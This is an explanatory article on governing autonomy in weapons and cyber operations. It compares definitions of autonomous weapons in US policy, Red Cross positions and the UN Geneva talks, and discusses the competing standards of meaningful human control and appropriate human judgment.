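# Governing autonomy in weapons, cyber operations and automated defence

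## Weapons that choose their targets and the decision to permit them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and engage them (apply force to them) without further human intervention. The land mine, which is older than the computer, is a crude example because nobody chooses the person or vehicle that sets it off. Modern versions combine sensors and software with a gun, a missile or a flying bomb. A close relative, the autonomous cyber capability, is software that carries out tasks in computer networks without real-time human control. Governments decide how much autonomy to permit, and lawyers and ethicists have advised them and argued with them for more than a decade.

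Such weapons "choose" targets only in a loose sense. Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that a person switches the weapon on and software then compares sensor data with a target profile. The profile is a stored general description, such as the shape of a military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person therefore does not know specifically what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wrote in CSIS's 2022 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that traditional software is enough for some military tasks.

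### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, and the dispute over autonomy concerns some steps far more than others. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) lists six in the targeting doctrine that its services share: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

1. *Find.* An aircraft's sensors or a special forces team detect something that might be a target. Staff may discard it, put it on a list of things that nobody may strike, keep watching, or take it further.
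2. *Fix.* Staff focus sensors on the truck to confirm what it is, establish its exact position and estimate how long it will stay exposed.
3. *Track.* Sensors follow the truck. If they lose it, staff probably have to repeat the fix, and possibly start again from the beginning.
4. *Target.* The decision falls here. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. They estimate the harm to people and property nearby and match a weapon to the job. Then someone with the authority to do so approves the attack, or refuses.
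5. *Engage.* The order goes to a crew, who must receive it and understand it. They go on checking the truck's identity up to and during the strike, in case a change in the surroundings alters the decision.
6. *Assess.* Observers establish whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack.

In practice, the listed steps overlap and repeat. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps and the assessment with a much shorter round of approvals.

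Machines already do much of this work. Under American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, may use software to track and identify possible targets, point them out to its operator, time the shot and steer the missile on its final approach. A decision-support system has a narrower role, proposing targets or actions that a person approves or rejects. In both cases a person still carries out the fourth step for a particular truck at a particular place and time. With an autonomous weapon nobody does this, so whoever activates it has to do the checking beforehand for every truck that might match the profile.

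### A gun, a circling munition and a piece of malware

The first of three weapons that illustrate the range is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre ship's gun that the U.S. Navy first installed in 1980, on the carrier *Coral Sea*. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at anti-ship missiles that have got past a fleet's outer defences. Such a missile may be seconds from impact, which is too little time for a chain of approvals. According to the Navy's public fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment", which covers all six steps. The crew switches it on, watches it and stops it if something goes wrong. The current model can also engage helicopters and small fast boats, which, unlike a missile, may have people aboard.

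A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives onto it. Harpy, made by the Israeli manufacturer IAI, hunts air-defence radars. According to CSIS, in autonomous mode it can circle for up to nine hours while it scans for radio emissions that match a library of enemy radars, then home in on the source of a match. IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), advertises "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and IAI tells buyers that they can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. The launching crew chooses an area and a type of target, but not a particular radar. With most loitering munitions on the market, an operator authorises each strike. IAI offers a smaller model, the Mini Harpy, with a person in the loop or with fully autonomous operation "as an option", so the customer as well as the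 engineer determines how autonomous the weapon is.

The last example is NotPetya, malicious software that struck on 27 June 2017, spreading from computer to computer on its own and wrecking the machines it reached. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), a Pennsylvania health system lost the computers it used for cardiology, radiology, surgery and other work for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. NotPetya cost the health system, a large drug company and a FedEx subsidiary nearly $1 billion in total. American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other attacks, which they described as part of an effort to undermine Ukraine and several other targets. No court had tried the charges when the department announced them.

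These cases differ in how much the people responsible could know when they activated or released the weapon. A Phalanx crew knows where the gun is, roughly what will trigger it and that any engagement will happen close to the ship. A crew that launches a Harpy knows what kind of object it will attack, but for hours afterwards cannot say which one or who will be beside it. The people who released NotPetya could not have listed the computers it would reach.

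Estimates of how common these weapons are vary widely, mostly because people count different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". Allen, who includes missile defences and cyber weapons, wrote in 2022 that dozens of militaries already used autonomous weapons and that this use was broadly accepted.

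### Three rules from the laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict. Three of them come up whenever lawyers discuss autonomy.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only the combatants and military objects. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

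All three call for judgement about a particular situation. A radar is a military object wherever it stands, but a school is a military objective only while troops are using it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that human commanders and combatants owe these duties, whatever equipment they use. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination. The ICRC campaigns for new restrictions, so its reading of the law is not neutral. American policy is close to the ICRC's position on this point, because it also requires a person to determine that the weapon's use will comply with the law of war. The disagreement is over how specific that determination must be, and how long before the strike a person may make it.

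### The question to settle

Which decisions may people delegate to a machine, under what conditions, and who answers for the result?

The first part concerns which steps of an attack software may carry out. A state might let software track anything but not select targets, or let it select missiles as targets but never people.

Present practice offers the most guidance on the conditions of use. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in position, and almost all are supervised by a human operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their consequences were grave enough that states wrote treaties about them. The ICRC also sees these practices loosening as militaries invest in swarms, bring AI into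 targeting and widen the range of targets. No treaty requires a state to follow all of these practices together, and a state could relax many of them by changing its own orders.

An investigation into an unlawful strike normally starts with the person who fired and the officer who gave the order. Davison asks who will explain why an autonomous weapon struck a civilian bus. The person who activated it may not have intended the strike or been able to foresee it. Some philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Others deny that such gaps exist.

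### Who takes part in deciding

Defence ministries have the most direct say in whether to permit autonomous weapons, because they commission, test and buy them and write the orders under which soldiers use them. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (the Directive), requires senior officials' approval for some autonomous weapons but bans none outright.

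Legislatures control funding and can demand information. The US Congress has mostly demanded information. The defence secretary must notify its defence committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days, and report to them every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the country has approved and deployed. Congress could also restrict funds or write the Directive's requirements into law.

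The main forum for negotiations between states is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Weapons Convention), whose 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a handful of military powers can block what most of the others want. Two kinds of outside organisation influence the talks but have no vote. The ICRC, which describes itself as the guardian of the laws of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons aimed at people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, lobbies governments and keeps a tally of their positions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the coalition's count that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement in November 2026. That is a much looser test than support for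 a pre-emptive ban, which the Congressional Research Service says about 30 countries and some 165 non-governmental organisations have called for.

Suppliers also have a say in whether their AI models are used in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had reportedly asked the companies that sell it AI models to allow "all lawful purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary then directed his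 department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March. The dispute was about permission in advance, and as of April 2026 nobody had publicly shown that the Pentagon was running Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon.

### From 2012 to 2026

The United States issued the first version of the Directive on 21 November 2012, becoming the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. Its stated aim, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. In 2013 the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement first called on states to consider the humanitarian impact of such weapons, and Davison dates the Geneva process to the same year. Informal meetings of experts under the Weapons Convention began in 2014,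 and in 2017 the parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the parties reaffirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, as did the UN General Assembly in resolutions of 2023 and 2024. The United States revised the Directive in January 2023. That November it also issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. In November 2026 the parties to the Weapons Convention could not agree to negotiate a treaty. They gave the expert group two more years to draft a text and left its legal force open.

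## What counts as autonomy in a weapon

As Allen pointed out at CSIS, neither the Directive nor any other Pentagon policy requires a person to authorise each engagement, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears in none of them. Yet in February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American counter-drone weapons, said that Pentagon policy required such authorisation, and two months later the trade outlet Breaking Defense described a similar requirement as official policy. The confusion arises partly because people use "autonomous" for at least three different properties of a weapon.

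### Three properties under one word

The American analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz distinguished three properties in a 2015 working paper for the Center for a New American Security: the role of the person, the complexity of the machine, and the function that the machine performs by itself.

The loop terms describe a person's role in an attack. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon strikes only after that person approves. With a person *on the loop*, it strikes unless a supervisor stops it. With the person *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), roughly matches "in the loop" to the American semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is inexact for a fire-and-forget missile, which American policy treats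 as semi-autonomous even though the pilot is in the loop only when choosing the target aircraft and is out of it during the missile's flight. The loop terms therefore mean little unless the writer specifies which step of the attack they refer to.

Engineers often rank machines by complexity, from automatic through automated to autonomous. A tripwire that sets off a charge is automatic, because the same input always produces the same result. An automated machine follows a longer set of fixed rules. Only a machine that can pursue a goal in circumstances its designers did not spell out is autonomous. There are no agreed boundaries between the three categories.

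Mixing this scale with the others can make sources seem to disagree when they are measuring different things. Allen classifies weapons by function, and counts the decades-old Harpy as an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande measure sophistication in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), and reserve "genuine" autonomy for a drone that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike it. They conclude that nobody has fielded a drone that does all of this, and that Russia's V2U comes closest.

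Artificial intelligence is different again, since it is a way of building software and can serve almost any purpose. When American officers call a system "AI-enabled", they nearly always mean it uses machine learning, which derives its rules from example data. Allen notes that Russian manufacturers routinely apply the label to robotic systems that use no machine learning. Even an accurate label may reveal little about a weapon's autonomy. If engineers used machine learning to improve one sensor on an F-35 fighter, the aircraft would contain AI, but the pilot would still choose the targets.

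Which function is autonomous matters most for policy. In 2020 the head of the Pentagon's hypersonics office wanted future missiles to use autonomy and AI to "optimize flight characteristics". That does not affect a weapon's class under the Directive, because it concerns how the missile flies, not how its target is chosen. A sophisticated cruise missile that uses terrain data to steer itself to coordinates entered by a planner is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Even a device as simple as a buried charge with a pressure plate, however, applies force to a target that no person picked.

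### The three American classes

The US Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the revision kept the 2012 definition. The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this did not change the meaning, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

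An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because, even under supervision, it can select and engage targets without further input. It is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. Phalanx in its automatic mode is an example.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may rank the selected targets by priority, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

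The Directive's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of ships. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who orders an attack on the column of tanks crossing a certain bridge has selected a group, but one who orders an attack on any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon.

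Some homing missiles fly towards an area with their seekers off, then switch them on and lock on to what they find. The Directive treats these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the targets an operator selected. A missile's classification therefore depends on how the crew uses it as well as on its design.

The Directive does not apply to mines, although a mine arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon word for word. It also does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as laser-guided ones.

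### The Red Cross definition and the Geneva text

The ICRC's *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, so that the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The organisation's 2025 position paper gives as examples mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in guns such as Phalanx, and active protection systems that shoot down rockets approaching a vehicle. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to targets defined beforehand. Decision-support systems are outside the paper's scope.

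A later ICRC edition (2026) adopts the phrases "once activated" and "without further human intervention", which brings it very close to the American wording. The main remaining difference concerns mines, though the ICRC also has no semi-autonomous class.

States took longer to agree on wording. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that the Geneva experts did not need a working definition, since the laws of war already governed every weapon. By 2025 delegates were arguing over single verbs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week in which "identify" was among the most debated words. The chair's draft at that point covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. The next published version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage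 a target, without intervention by a human operator". Adding "identify" can only narrow the category, because a weapon then has to perform all three functions to fall within it.

Two other provisions in that draft broaden the category instead. A weapon still counts even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. It also counts if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects, so the word "lethal" in the group's title does little to limit the category.

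The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Earlier that day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the group understood the characterisation to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals to make it depend on a system's purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class still falls within the characterisation. This is close to the American position on target groups. Turkey, however, recorded its view that the paragraph on the characterisation is only descriptive and does not bind future discussions.

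### Two definitions that leave out almost every existing weapon

From 2011 British military doctrine set a much higher threshold for autonomy. The Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing among courses of action to bring about a desired state. A machine that followed predefined rules in response to its sensors was merely automated, so neither Phalanx nor Harpy counted as autonomous. The government could therefore say truthfully that Britain had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any, while its forces used systems that the ICRC would have called autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to bring the definition into line with other countries'. The threshold looks less remote than it did in 2011, now that software agents carry out plain-language instructions, but a radar-guided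 gun such as Phalanx still falls far short of it.

China reached a similar result by another route. Its 2018 position paper, as quoted by Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gave lethal autonomous weapons five features:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole of the task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
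- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any armed force would want a weapon with all five features, since it would be a machine that does not distinguish enemy from friend and cannot be switched off. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the features slightly differently, as marks of an "unacceptable" system, and proposes a legal ban on systems that have all of them. An "acceptable" system may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time.

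China argues for this narrow category on the grounds that autonomy at some steps of an attack need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence. That is a reasonable objection to a blanket ban, but it does not explain why a ban should cover only weapons that are unstoppable, indiscriminate *and* able to learn. The paper's two categories also leave a large gap. A munition that nobody can recall after launch, but that attacks only radars and never learns, fits neither the "unacceptable" category nor the "acceptable" one.

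### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same five weapons and tools. The ICRC and the Pentagon classify some of them explicitly, and the other classifications are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Case | The Directive | Red Cross | Geneva text, 2025–26 | Older British definition | China's five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Outside its scope | Autonomous | Doubtful: a pressure plate hardly "identifies" anything | Not autonomous | Not covered: it does not learn |
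| Homing torpedo | Semi-autonomous if fired at a chosen ship, autonomous if sent to search | Autonomous only if it finds its own target | Probably autonomous if it is able to search | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition, in autonomous mode | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| Drone that finishes its flight alone after an operator has locked the target and the signal is jammed | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, if it can do no more than this | Not autonomous | Not covered |
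| Decision-support system whose proposals a person approves in seconds | Semi-autonomous if part of a weapon system, otherwise outside its scope | Outside the paper's scope | Not autonomous, if the approval counts as intervention | Not autonomous | Not covered |

An old anti-personnel mine with no self-destruct device has four of the five features on China's list. It kills, works without human control, cannot be turned off from a distance and does not distinguish between a soldier and a child. It lacks only the capacity to learn, so this simple weapon comes closer to the Chinese list than any modern drone in the table.

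Whether the torpedo counts as autonomous can change from one shot to the next, so examining the weapon alone can't settle it. If a submarine crew has tracked a warship and fires the torpedo so that its seeker switches on beside that ship, with no other vessel near, the crew has selected the target. If the same crew fires the same torpedo into a busy strait to attack the first ship it detects, the torpedo selects the target.

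The jammed drone is probably the most common of the five in current wars, because radio links are the weak point of remotely piloted weapons. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, although an operator flew them for most of the mission. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, Tan reports, operators chose the final target groups on their screens and the drones could correct their flight after losing the signal. The definitions work well here as long as the drone stays locked on its target. If it loses sight of the chosen truck behind a barn and dives on a similar truck that emerges from the other side, it has attacked a target the operator did not select. A developer who enables the drone to search again after losing its lock has therefore changed the weapon's legal character, perhaps with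 a small software update.

None of the definitions sets a minimum time for approving a target proposed by a decision-support system, or specifies how closely a person must examine the proposal. An officer who studies a target for an hour before approving it and one who clicks through a list, approving a target every few seconds, have both formally made a selection. No definition of the weapon can determine whether the second officer exercises any real control, because that depends on standards of human control.

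### What depends on the choice

The definition first determines which weapons a treaty covers. A ban on everything the ICRC calls autonomous would outlaw ship-defence guns and the systems that protect tanks from rockets, so the ICRC combines its broad definition with narrower prohibitions and proposes regulating the rest. A ban limited to weapons with China's five features would not take any known weapon out of service. Milder rules, such as those on testing and human control, would also apply only to weapons that meet the definition, though the ordinary laws of war would still apply to the others. Shortly before the September session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft characterisation "the foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urged states not to reduce its scope.

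Inside the Pentagon, a weapon's class determines whether its programme needs approval from senior officials. Weapons meant to operate only semi-autonomously do not need this additional review, and neither do some operator-supervised defences against objects. A programme manager who wants to avoid the delay has a reason to keep a weapon semi-autonomous, or at least to describe it that way.

Classification is harder when a weapon can do more than its users let it do. Tan's example is the Altius drone, made by the American defence company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. Tan concludes that forces reportedly run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Under the Directive, the classification depends on the modes in which the department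 intends the weapon to function. On the Geneva chair's reading, it depends on what the weapon is capable of, so the same drone could count as semi-autonomous under the Directive but autonomous on the chair's reading.

Both tests have drawbacks. A test based on intended use is hard for outsiders to check, and a commander can change the use overnight. A 2021 UN report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputed this and says that an operator carries out such strikes. A test based on capability avoids arguments about what the operator was doing at the time. But it would cover many weapons that crews always fire at targets people have chosen, and inspectors would have to examine software that armies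 are reluctant to show them.

### Whether to update the American categories

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the Directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December.

Tan's July article argued for an update rather than a complete overhaul. Tan's main complaint is that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". Suppose reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Tan adds that it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the swarm then breaks the laws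 of war.

Part of this complaint is weaker than it looks, because Just Security only infers from the Directive's examples that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad a group, while the glossary explicitly excludes general classes and types. This exclusion also suggests an answer to the puzzle of the scattered tanks. Drones that can keep track of the individual vehicles the operator selected are still attacking the group. If they can only recognise tanks of the same model, they are attacking a type, and the swarm is acting as an autonomous weapon. Still, a brigade staff should not have to work this out during an operation, and adding a worked example to the Directive would take very little effort.

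Tan's other request concerns "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear which class such a system belongs to when it drafts an attack plan and passes parts of it to separate weapons.

The main argument for keeping the categories unchanged is that they do not depend on a particular technology. The test of selecting and engaging targets works for a 1980s gun and for a drone with a neural network, so the drafters need not rewrite it whenever software improves. Allen argued in 2022 that the Directive needed no broad rewrite, a view shared by the Pentagon and the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI. Allen instead wanted clarifications, some of them in a handbook, because officers were misreading sound rules. Allen was writing before the 2023 revision and most of the drone war in Ukraine,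 so the argument is not a direct reply to Tan. Their positions are still similar, since both would keep the three classes. There is also a diplomatic reason for caution, because the American, Red Cross and Geneva wordings have converged and a new American definition could make them diverge again.

Bondar and Mande want a larger change. They argue that the category is still taken to mean the drone or the missile, although the decision to strike is increasingly made by software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether built into a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This seems right for software that can itself order a launch. The present text leaves the status of such software open to dispute because it exempts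 systems that are "not weapon systems". Elsewhere they speak of covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is far looser and might include an intelligence database. Even their formal definition would not cover the fifth case in the table, a targeting program that waits for an officer to click "approve", because even a very quick click is human intervention.

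## Human control and human judgment as standards

Two rival standards address how much a person must know and decide before using force, which the definitions leave out. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many states favour *meaningful human control*, while the United States requires *appropriate levels of human judgment*.

### What each phrase demands

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in 2013. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 had already warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force.

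Article 36 (2016) rests the phrase on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have real control either. The group lists four elements that control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users;
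- accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place;
- a person who judges and acts in time, and who can step in later if the weapon runs for long;
- accountability, both for the commander and for those who supply the technology and the information.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". If a commander could call a swarm's week-long search of a province one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover hundreds of strikes. Article 36 wants to prevent such a broad definition of an attack. Whether existing law already does so is a separate dispute.

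The American phrase comes from the Directive, which since 2012 has required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the government treats "appropriate" as flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and it does not have to involve manual control.

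Article 36 therefore asks for a fresh judgement on every attack and a way to intervene in long ones. In a later submission, it also called for a treaty prohibiting systems that target people directly (Article 36, 2024). Under the Directive, by contrast, a commander may launch a weapon against a whole class of targets even if nobody can recall it, provided that senior officials have approved the weapon and the commander has used due care.

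The American standard covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, and it already binds the engineers and testers of the world's largest military. As Human Rights Watch acknowledges, the 2023 revision also requires designs that keep an engagement within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions, which is close to what Article 36 means by control. The standard also explicitly requires judgement, which control does not guarantee. An operator who steers a drone by joystick has complete control in the everyday sense but may still judge badly.

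The choice between "control" and "judgment" is deliberate. The 2023 revision removed several references to "control", and an unnamed official told campaigners that the term had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon.

Critics call both phrases vague, and they are right. Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the Directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. In another paper, Article 36 describes "meaningful human control" as a "placeholder". The group argues that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and that the adjective is there to make states answer it. That is a fair reply to a diplomat who prefers another adjective, but it doesn't help an engineer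 who has to determine whether a particular weapon meets the standard. The vagueness of the American phrase creates a further problem, since the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a mid-2026 NOTUS news report from Washington, gives two examples of the resulting confusion. A defence official repeated the misreading Allen had pointed out, citing the Directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define those levels.

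### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose an account of control based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia is not responding to reasons, and the process behind a brainwashed person's action is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to the larger system made up of the weapon, its software and the people around it.

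*Tracking* requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with two hypotheticals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would register children if they were present at the target, and would not report any if there were none. Its behaviour must then change accordingly.

A good test record does not prove that a system relies on the right features. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A targeting program could make the same mistake if its training pictures always showed military trucks on dirt roads. It might score well on similar pictures and then identify a farmer's lorry on a dirt road as a military truck.

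*Tracing* is the requirement that at least one person in the design or use of the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. That responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake properly at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander may be responsible for a munition that nobody could stop after launch. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical means of acting on the responsibility, so simply naming somebody is not enough.

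On this account, control does not depend on whether a person is in the loop. A weapon could satisfy both conditions with no operator at the controls if its designers and commanders had done enough beforehand, and it might satisfy neither even if a person approves every strike. A system can also be fully under human control and serve an evil purpose.

Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always favour one action. Suppose a commander must weigh destroying a bridge against the expected deaths of four civilians. The two have no common scale, and competent officers might reasonably decide either way. It is then unclear what the software should track, and the person accountable for the result cannot point to a reason that settled the matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also concede that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about which norms a system should follow,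 and they leave open how reliable the tracking must be. Their account is more useful for identifying false control than for deciding what limits an officer should set before a launch.

### Limits that an officer can set

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, come much closer to usable instructions. Their study, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, asks two things of whoever uses an autonomous weapon. The user must be reasonably certain of its effects in the place of use, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. Three sets of measures serve those ends:

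- *Limits on the weapon* cover the type of target, the duration and area of operation, the size of the effects, and fail-safes such as self-destruction.
- *Limits on the environment* mean using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- *Provisions for supervision* give trained people a view of what is happening, together with the time and the means to intervene.

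The measures partly substitute for one another, so weakness in one set calls for more of the others. For example, suppose a crew launches a radar-seeking loitering munition like the Harpy on two missions, with the same software and warhead each time.

| Measure | Empty sea, twenty minutes | City, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Radars on warships, which are military by nature | Radars on army trucks, which are military by nature but may park beside homes |
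| Duration | The crew's information is at most twenty minutes old | The crew's information may be six hours old |
| Area | A large box may contain no civilians | A few streets may contain thousands |
| Environment | The force can declare an exclusion zone and check it for ships | Nobody can empty the streets or keep them empty |
| Supervision | Helpful, but perhaps not essential | Essential, and dependent on a radio link that the enemy may jam |

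Duration affects the risk to civilians more than it might seem. Suppose that in any twenty-minute period there is a 1 per cent chance of a civilian coming within the blast radius of a target. If the eighteen such periods in six hours are independent, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance per period, which is plausible for a city street, the figure is 85 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the increase in risk over time explains why Article 36 and Boulanin and colleagues both treat the passage of time as a loss of control.

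The commander could make the city mission safer by cutting it to twenty minutes, confining the munition to one block that a surveillance drone is watching, and having it destroy itself if the link fails. If that is still too risky, an operator could approve the particular radar as a target before the munition dives, but the munition would then no longer be operating autonomously. The sea mission also requires somebody to confirm that the sea is empty and that the library of radar signals excludes neutral and merchant ships. Boulanin and colleagues expect weapons aimed at people to need supervision or direct control almost everywhere, because a soldier can surrender or collapse wounded at any moment.

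Supervision also takes many people. The study cites a staffing rule by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. One munition with one payload would need three people, and twenty of them would need forty-one. An army that buys a swarm to save labour will not want to follow that rule. Attention also fades, so a supervisor is a weaker safeguard in the sixth hour over the city than in the first.

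### Approval without judgement

Boulanin and colleagues describe four ways of dividing a targeting decision between a person and a machine. The person may choose the target unaided, choose from a list that the machine supplies, approve a target that the machine has picked, or hold a veto while the machine acts. The second and third arrangements count as remote control only if the person deliberates adequately. Otherwise, they write, such systems could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". Inspecting the hardware cannot establish whether a system meets this test, because the test depends on what operators do in practice.

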